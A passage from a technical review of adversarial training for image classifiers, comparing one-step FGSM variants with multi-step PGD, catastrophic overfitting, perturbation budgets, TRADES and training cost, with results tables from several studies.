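In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter found that one step can work if it starts from a random point in the cube. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts. The runs below differ only in the starting point and size of the single step. Each run took about 12 minutes.

| Start | α | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
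|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

In a finer sweep, robust accuracy rose with α up to 10/255 and dropped to zero for steps above 11/255.

The paper's abstract describes this method as no less effective than PGD training. The comparison behind that claim is with Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, which came from a different network and a weaker test attack. When Wong and colleagues ran 7-step PGD training on their own network, it reached 50.69%, or 4.6 points more than their best one-step result. (The PGD run lasted 40 epochs, meaning passes through the training data, and the one-step runs 30.)

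The 7-step run took 69 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for Mądry and colleagues' code on the same hardware. Most of the time saved therefore came from the different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, which also speed up PGD training. Per epoch, 7-step training took 4.1 times as long as one-step training, close to the factor of 4 expected from the number of passes (8 versus 2).

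On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Wong and colleagues tested the effects of the starting point and the step size separately, using ten random seeds for each combination. An older one-step method, which drew starting points from a smaller cube and used a step size of α = 0.15, had a mean robust accuracy of 34.58% and a standard deviation of 36 points, which means some runs worked and others failed. Doubling only the step size lowered the mean to 26.53%. Keeping the original step size but drawing starting points from the full cube raised it to 72.92%. Both changes together gave a mean of 86.21% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

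### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network trains normally for many epochs, then loses nearly all its resistance to PGD within an epoch or two, though it still resists the one-step attack used in training.

The bent score from the earlier worked example shows how this can happen. Replace the fixed weight on its last term with an adjustable weight c:

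s = x1 − 2·x2 + c·max(0, x2 − 0.25)

As before, the score at the original input, (0.5, 0.2), is 0.1, and FGSM moves to the corner (0.4, 0.3) whatever the value of c. The score at that corner is −0.2 + 0.05·c, so training on it increases c. At c = 5 the corner's score is 0.05 and FGSM no longer finds a mistake. At c = 10 it is 0.30, higher than at the original input. But halfway along the line to the corner, at (0.45, 0.25), the score is −0.05 for every c, so increasing c doesn't fix the mistake there.

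In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in a real network that had collapsed during training at ε = 8/255. When they attacked it with FGSM steps of different lengths, its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was finding nearly the worst input. Then accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

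They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point in the cube around it. A value of 1 means that the gradient has the same direction at both points, as it does for a linear loss. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The gradient at the start was then almost useless for predicting the slope a short distance away, and a single long step leaves no chance to correct the direction.

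The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not attribute the collapse to individual filters.

Checking a network once per epoch is too infrequent to show how catastrophic overfitting starts. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 25 to 100 batches. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy collapsed. Accuracy under 10-step PGD then fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A 3-step PGD test with steps of 2/255 missed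 the collapse and showed robust accuracy rising to 86%. Wong and colleagues detected collapses with a 5-step check on one batch, so a quick test can work, but it needs more than three short steps.

Pan argues that training cannot undo the collapse because the collapse barely changes the training loss. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. The 7.5% figure probably makes the loss look flatter along this line than it is. Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class to only about 64%. This keeps the loss above roughly 1.4 even for a perfect network. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a 7.5% change is a fair part of the range that training can affect.

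The budget at which one-step training collapses depends on the start, the step size and the dataset:

- **Plain FGSM on CIFAR-10** works up to ε = 6/255.
- **A random start with α = 1.25ε** extends this to 9/255. At 10/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0% robust accuracy.
- **Two steps of ε/2** survive at 8/255 but collapse at larger budgets.
- **On ImageNet**, a collection of over a million photographs, one-step training does not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

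### Competing explanations for the random start

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. They argued that FGSM started from the image itself always lands on a corner of the cube, so the network learns to be robust only at corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running 10-step PGD training and moving every result to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners did not reduce robustness when a multi-step search chose the corner.

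Their own explanation was length. A random start followed by clipping leaves some coordinates short of the edge, which makes the perturbation shorter in Euclidean distance, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. They derived the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel:

√(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

With α = 1.25ε, the formula gives about 0.89ε, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. Plain FGSM with α = 7/255 should therefore do as well as FGSM with the random start, and it did, reaching 45.35% against 45.60% when both runs were stopped before any collapse. With α = 8/255, plain FGSM reached only 36.35%. The formula also explains the zero at α = 16/255 in the table above, because a step of 2ε takes every coordinate to the edge from any start, which makes the perturbation as long as plain FGSM's.

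Perturbation length cannot fully explain the collapse, because de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues later prevented it with perturbations longer than plain FGSM's. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as related to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. This account is consistent with label leaking and with FGSM accuracy rising above clean accuracy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

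### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · (1 − cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at x + η)

where η is random noise from the cube and λ sets the strength. The penalty keeps the loss close to linear inside the cube, so that one step is enough. It prevented collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it gives about 48% robust accuracy.

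Training with GradAlign takes three times as long as with FGSM, because the weight update has to differentiate a gradient. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, halved the time by aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients. GradAlign also needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, λ was 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255, and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it was 2.5 at 8/255.

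de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed a cheaper fix called N-FGSM. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes one signed step of size ε from there, and does not clip the result back to the ε-cube. The training inputs can therefore be up to 3ε from the original image in any pixel. Earlier methods clipped, and clipping removes part of the signed step whenever the noise has already used up the budget. N-FGSM takes no longer than FGSM with a random start, and its robust accuracy matched or exceeded GradAlign's.

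Robust accuracy depends on both the noise and the step size. Without noise, FGSM collapsed even at larger step sizes. With noise of up to ε, robust accuracy was 49.68% at a step size of α = 1.25ε but zero at α = 1.5ε. If the noise and the step are independent, N-FGSM's default settings typically change each pixel by about 1.5ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM, which is the evidence against the explanation based on perturbation length.

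The default settings do not always work. De Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise to 3ε on SVHN at 12/255, and they used 4ε with a wider network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12%, FGSM with a random start 16.49%, and plain FGSM 0.08%. At the same budget, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that the random-start version collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not. ImageNet runs take too much compute to repeat many times, and near the threshold for collapse the outcome may depend on the random seed.

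PathMNIST, a set of small images of human tissue, is a harder test. Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM had only 1.90% robust accuracy on it under AutoAttack. They also could not find settings that made the older one-step methods work well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Returns to additional steps

Wong et al. used the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and the same test attack (50 steps with 10 restarts) as Andriushchenko and Flammarion, so one table can include both sets of results. All one-step runs here use a random start and α = 1.25ε.

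| Dataset and ε | K | Robust accuracy (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 46.06 | *Fast is better than free* |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.60 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 | 50.69 | *Fast is better than free* |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 50.48 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 | 22.24 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10 | 30.65 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
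| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | 88.77 | *Fast is better than free* |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 40 | 89.90 | *Fast is better than free* |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from one to seven adds nearly five points, and increasing it from seven to ten adds nothing measurable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested on 1,000 images, which alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points and could hide a small gain from the last three steps. Two steps are enough to train at this budget without collapse, but the gains could level off anywhere between two and seven steps.

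Few experiments use more than ten steps. In Cevher's figures for BETA, going from 10 steps to 20 raised accuracy under the APGD attack by one point and lowered clean accuracy by three. On MNIST, 40 steps did only about one point better than a single step.

Extra steps help more at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, the gap between one step and ten is over eight points, even though the one-step run stopped before it collapsed. de Jorge and colleagues also found that the gap between 10-step PGD and N-FGSM widens as ε grows. They say a 10-step attack takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM's single step. Over the whole of training, the ratio is closer to 5.5, because both methods also need a forward and a backward pass for each weight update.

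The starting point matters much less once the search has several steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion started their PGD training searches at the image itself because a random start brought no improvement. Restarts matter mainly in testing. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against one 40-step search and 90.4% accurate against the worst of 20 such searches. But on ImageNet, Wong and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with one restart (43.46%) as with ten (43.43%).

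### One-step training in 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same networks, schedule and data at ε = 8/255. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under 10-step PGD, so if a run collapsed late, they evaluated an earlier checkpoint. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy measured by AutoAttack. Here, both PGD and the one-step methods use weight averaging. The last row is a newer method from Pan, tested under the same protocol.

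| Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Time on CIFAR-10 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| PGD, multi-step | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| One step with weight resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |

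LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information from the one-step attack, comes within half a point of PGD on all three datasets and takes well under half the time. In the 2020 experiments, one-step training with a random start was four or five points behind PGD. GradAlign narrowed that gap but took three times as long to train as FGSM.

This comparison is weaker evidence about K itself, because the strongest one-step methods add terms to the loss or change how the attack starts, and the PGD baseline does neither. N-FGSM is closer to a plain one-step version of PGD, and it trails PGD by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Weight averaging made a bigger difference than these gaps, as PGD training without it scored only 44.33% on CIFAR-10.

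One-step methods are also less reliable. NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100. ELLE averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three seeds.

The method in the last row of the table undoes collapse. Pan keeps a running average of the weights, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update and so barely follows a sudden drift. Whenever validation accuracy under 10-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, training resets the weights to this average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. The outcome can depend heavily on when the reset happens. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when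 the average had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. Four runs are also too few to establish a low collapse rate, since Pan notes that zero collapses in four is consistent with a true rate as high as 53%. Resets cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts α during training. Let p be the signs of the gradient g at the start of the step, and g′ the gradient at its end, which the weight update computes anyway. The ratio v = (p·g′)/‖g‖₁ is 1 if the loss is linear and falls as the gradient turns. The next batch then uses

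α = 0.02/(1 − v), with a maximum of 2ε

where v is a running average over batches. For ε = 8/255, α is at its maximum whenever v is above about 0.68 and shrinks to about 5/255 when v reaches zero. Each pixel channel takes a random step between zero and α. On CIFAR-10 the maximum applied almost throughout training, but on PathMNIST the step size kept changing, and SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack there, where N-FGSM had 1.90%.

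Teymourian and colleagues' PathMNIST experiments suggest that collapse depends more on step size than on a lack of variety in the perturbations, the cause they propose. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was 45.56% for the full method, 45.35% without the random sampling, and 17.23% without the adaptive step size.

### Setting α from ε and K

For one search step from a random start with clipping, the experiments support a step size α between ε and 1.25ε, but only if ε is small enough to avoid collapse. Without clipping, the best-tested setting is α = ε with noise of up to 2ε, and a larger α needs more noise.

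For 7 to 10 steps, α = 2ε/K is a reasonable default. It makes the total distance 2ε, enough to cross the cube from one side to the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used this formula for K = 10, and the total distance in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting is 1.75ε. The formula is supported only by the good results of networks trained this way, because none of these studies varied α in training while holding K fixed above one. It does not extend to very short searches. For K = 1 it gives α = 2ε, and training with that value collapsed in Wong and colleagues' experiment. For K = 2 it gives α = ε, twice the tested value.

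The step size α should also grow with the perturbation budget ε. De Jorge and colleagues kept α at 2/255 for 10-step PGD at every ε. The ten steps can cover a total distance of 2.5ε when ε is 8/255, but only 1.25ε when ε is 16/255. The cube is 2ε wide, so at the larger budget a search that starts near one face cannot reach the opposite one.

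## Experiments on the size of the perturbation budget

While K and α determine how thoroughly PGD searches the ball, ε determines which changes the network learns to disregard.

### Customary budgets

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which most papers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm therefore lets an attack change every colour value by up to 8 levels. The usual budgets for MNIST (0.3) and CIFAR-10 (8/255) come from Mądry and colleagues' experiments. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still trains at 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255. The MNIST budget is far larger, at about 76 levels, but the digits are almost pure white on black, so a change of 0.3 cannot turn a digit pixel into a background pixel.

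The perturbation budget used for ImageNet has decreased over time. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists a 2018 network trained at 16/256. Wong and colleagues later used 2/255 and 4/255, and 4/255 is now the common choice.

In the Euclidean norm, *Robust Alignment* uses a budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, on CIFAR images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used 0.314 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, an attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change every value by 2.3/255 or a single value by half its range. The single-value change falls outside the cube that allows changes of up to 8/255 per value, but the cube's corners are 1.74 from its centre in Euclidean distance, so neither region contains the other.

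Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared perturbation budgets with how people see the altered images. On CIFAR-10, changes of 8/255 are invisible, and changes of 32/255 often make the image look like a different class. At 16/255, some altered images still look like the original and others look partly like something else. On SVHN, changes are invisible only up to about 4/255. Low-contrast images appear to change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, so a single ε for a whole dataset is too strict for some images and too lenient for others.

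### Training at one budget and testing at several

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at each of five budgets and attacked every network at all five with 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training ε | Clean | Test 1/255 | Test 2/255 | Test 4/255 | Test 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
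| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Adversarial training can provide some robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. Training with a budget of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy at a test budget of 2/255 from 9% to 77%. Increasing the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises accuracy at a test budget of 8/255 by 6.5 points.

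If the true attack budget is uncertain, training with too large a budget reduces robust accuracy less than training with too small a budget. Against attacks of 4/255, the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 are equally accurate, and the network trained at 2/255 is four points less accurate. Training with too large a budget mainly reduces clean accuracy and accuracy against very small perturbations.

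The loss of clean accuracy depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 75.42% to 55.62%. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found a loss of only two points at a budget of 0.3. They also tried batches that were half clean and half adversarial. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%, so the mixture mostly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

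Drawing the training budget at random has a similar effect. Hou and Liu's network trained this way had 87.59% accuracy on clean images and 39.21% at 8/255, both between the results of the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255. Their method gives the network ε as an extra input, which adds 4.6% to the number of parameters. It reached 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255, but with different values of that input, so someone has to decide before each prediction how strong an attack to expect. The method also did not always match fixed-budget training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a wider network trained with it scored 21.82% at 8/255, against 39.61% for ordinary PGD training.

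### A model in which robustness costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about why clean accuracy falls. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which no training method could avoid this drop. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals η·y plus noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the noise. With η = 3/√d, the sign of the average is correct more than 99% of the time.

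An attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature so that together they look exactly like those of the other class. With 3,072 weak features, this takes a budget of 0.11, whereas reversing the strong feature takes at least 1.

For any classifier, let A be the probability that it contradicts both kinds of feature when they indicate the same class. Let B be the probability that it sides with the strong feature when they indicate different classes. Then

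error without attack = p·A + (1 − p)·B

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)·A + p·B

The attack always makes the weak features point to the wrong class. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, and p is at least one half, robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate. With p = 0.95 that factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy, and adversarial training of a linear classifier finds it. The bound follows from the data distribution, so even unlimited training data would not change it.

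### Separated classes and more data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are too far apart for this conflict to arise. If any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes of at most r, because a changed input is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. The classifier's scores are the distances to each class divided by r, so they have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

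They then measured the smallest maximum-norm distance between training images with different labels. It was 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.737 on MNIST. On SVHN it was 0.094 after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images. All three distances are more than twice the customary budget.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) gives an example with no gap between the classes. Inputs lie on a line, and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. A perturbation of up to ε can fool the perfect classifier at every point, while a constant classifier has a robust error of 50%.

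Yang and colleagues' theorem is sound, but their measurements are weak evidence that it applies. Points in high dimensions are usually far apart, whatever the distribution. In a sample of 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' model with 3,072 weak features, the closest pair with different labels would be about 3.8 apart, compared with an attack budget of 0.11. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

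The training experiments are more persuasive. A network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of them under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was both accurate and robust on images it had seen, so much of the shortfall on test images is a failure to generalise.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap in some cases. With TRADES, a training loss derived below, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With plain PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robust accuracy. The clean accuracy of every robust network remained well below the 93.81% achieved with ordinary training.

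More data is another possible remedy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images and a second network trains adversarially on the original and extra images. This can help when the problem is generalisation, but not when the data distribution itself makes robustness and accuracy conflict.

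Recent theory supports parts of both positions. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that, with a flexible enough set of classifiers, robustness reduces geometric accuracy, which concerns the position of the decision boundary, by at most a constant times √ε. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how fast error can fall as the sample grows, and shows that for a range of attack budgets, no classifier achieves the best guaranteed rates for both ordinary and adversarial error.

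### TRADES: a weight on robustness

Changing ε is one way to trade clean accuracy for robustness. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps ε fixed and changes a weight in the loss. For two classes, let the sign of a score f(x) be the prediction and let y be +1 or −1. An attack succeeds either because the network is already wrong at x, or because it is right at x but the score changes sign somewhere in the ball. These cases do not overlap, so

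robust error = natural error + boundary error

Zhang and colleagues bound both errors with a smoother loss φ, which is never negative, decreases, and is at least 1 at zero. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) is an example. If the network is wrong at x, then f(x)·y ≤ 0 and φ(f(x)·y) is at least 1. If the score changes sign at x′, then f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. Dividing that product by a positive number λ does not affect its sign, so φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is also at least 1. The robust error is therefore no larger than the average of

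φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

For several classes, the usual version is

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are, and β = 1/λ. Moving the weight outside the loss is a practical step that the two-class bound does not cover. The search for x′ starts from x plus a tiny amount of noise, because the divergence has zero gradient at x itself. The second term does not use the label, which makes TRADES convenient for unlabelled images.

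Zhang and colleagues varied β with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and with a 20-step PGD attack.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds less than half a point per point lost. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β over the whole range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

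In a wider network, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Later comparisons found a much smaller advantage. Addepalli and colleagues trained models with both methods at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES scored 49.42% and PGD training 48.58%, though TRADES had slightly lower clean accuracy. Hou and Liu also cite a 2020 result by Gowal and colleagues that plain adversarial training reaches comparable trade-offs if one adjusts the perturbation budget used in training.

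### Large budgets, warm-up and budgets per example

Training becomes much harder at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The next table, from Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, includes GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack. It also includes friendly adversarial training, which stops searching for an adversarial example soon after the network first misclassifies the perturbed input, and allows more steps past that point as training goes on.

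| Method | Training ε | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | GAMA, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |

PGD training at the larger budget raises robust accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Addepalli and colleagues blame conflicting labels, since an altered image of a frog may look partly like a deer but is still labelled a frog during training. Conflicting labels may explain the lost clean accuracy, but they do not explain why TRADES became less robust at 16/255 when trained at that budget, which looks more like a failure of optimisation.

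The same decline in clean accuracy occurs in one-step training, even without catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks with N-FGSM at four budgets and tested each network at the budget used to train it. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 87.40% to 61.20%, and accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 66.44% to 29.23%.

A warm-up schedule, which starts with a small ε and raises it during training, may avoid the optimisation problem. Addepalli and colleagues hold ε at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raise it linearly to 16/255. Their full method also does not require the model to predict the original label for the largest perturbations. It reached 80.24% clean accuracy, 50.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.73% under GAMA at 16/255.

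With the schedule but without the special treatment of large perturbations, the network still had 77.16% clean accuracy and 24.93% accuracy against perturbations of 16/255. A closely related method, which also perturbs the weights during training, reached 71.63% and 15.92% with a fixed budget of 16/255. The schedule probably explains much of the difference, although the two runs also differed in other ways, including data augmentation and weight averaging.

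Raising the perturbation budget only late in training had less effect. Extended adversarial training takes a network trained at 8/255 and trains it for five more epochs at 16/255. Combined with PGD training, it gave 80.68% clean accuracy and 17.81% accuracy under the GAMA attack at 16/255, compared with 79.38% and 18.18% for a tuned PGD baseline.

**Budgets per example.** Friendly adversarial training in effect gives a smaller budget to examples near the decision boundary. At 8/255, this raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 points, a better trade-off than most settings of β give. At 16/255, it recovered ten points of clean accuracy but lost almost four points of robustness at that budget. A related method stops the search once the wrong class leads by a set margin, which rises during training. It had 80.95% clean accuracy and 49.12% under AutoAttack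 at 8/255, against 79.38% and 48.68% for the tuned PGD baseline.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training gives each example its own perturbation budget. For each correctly classified example, it searches for the nearest point where the predicted label changes and trains on that point, which pushes the decision boundary away from the example. In the earlier linear example, that point is 0.033 away, so MMA would train there instead of at the full budget of 0.1. Misclassified examples receive ordinary training, and a cap stops the method from pushing distant boundaries further. Each update takes more computation because the search has to locate the boundary as well as cross it.

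### From one norm to another

Training in the maximum norm gives some protection against attacks measured in other norms. Addepalli and colleagues tested a wide CIFAR-10 network trained this way, which had 85.36% clean accuracy and 56.17% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its accuracy was 60.68% against Euclidean attacks of size 0.5, 28.86% against Euclidean attacks of size 1, 37.29% against ℓ1 attacks of size 5, and 39.09% against attacks that alter up to seven pixels.

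A Euclidean perturbation of size 1, spread evenly, changes each value by only 4.6 levels, well inside the 8/255 cube. Yet at least 27% of the test images were classified correctly under the attack inside the cube but misclassified under the Euclidean one, so the Euclidean attacks on those images must have concentrated their changes on fewer values.

Training with the maximum-norm schedule up to 16/255 improved accuracy more against attacks in other norms than against maximum-norm attacks. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points against maximum-norm attacks of size 8/255, by 5.7 points against Euclidean attacks of size 1, and by 8.4 points against ℓ1 attacks.

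### A probabilistic alternative

Under a worst-case budget, one harmful point in the ball counts as a failure, however rare such points are. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) instead aim to raise probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network resists a perturbation drawn at random around the input. They generate training examples with Langevin dynamics, a search that adds random noise at every gradient step, and replace the hard limit ε with a penalty on distance. They then give slightly less weight to examples with very high loss.

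On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and the largest noise scale tested, 0.2, the method reached 80.62% probabilistic robustness, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. At half that noise scale, the two were almost equal. The method's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training. With a wider network on CIFAR-100, it gained eight points of probabilistic robustness over PGD training but lost nearly seven points of accuracy under PGD attack. The method therefore suits systems that face random disturbances better than systems that face an attacker.

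The weighting is unlikely to explain these gains. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* multiplies the loss by 0.001 before computing the weights, so an example with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. In the ablation, removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.1 points for the wider CIFAR-100 network. Differences between training runs may account for much of these drops.

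The search takes 100 steps per example, compared with 10 for the PGD baseline, so training takes about nine times as much computation. One pass through CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on an RTX 5090. At that rate, the full 100 passes take nearly twelve hours.

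## Measured training cost and where extra compute pays

By the earlier estimates, PGD training should take K + 1 times as long as ordinary training if one counts passes, and (2K + 3) ÷ 3 times as long if one counts arithmetic. The ratios measured in timed runs fall on both sides of these two figures.

### Time per epoch

*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma) reports training times for two networks on CIFAR-10, each trained for 155 epochs with two graphics processors (GPUs). One network took 1.1 hours with ordinary training and 6.8 hours with 10-step PGD training, and the other took 2.2 and 14.7 hours. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports total times for several values of K. The table lists these results with CIFAR-100 timings from Shafahi and colleagues and MNIST timings from *Adversarial Training Without Input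 Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. A WideResNet is a residual network with extra channels in each layer.

| Study | Network | K | Measured multiple | K + 1 | (2K + 3) ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
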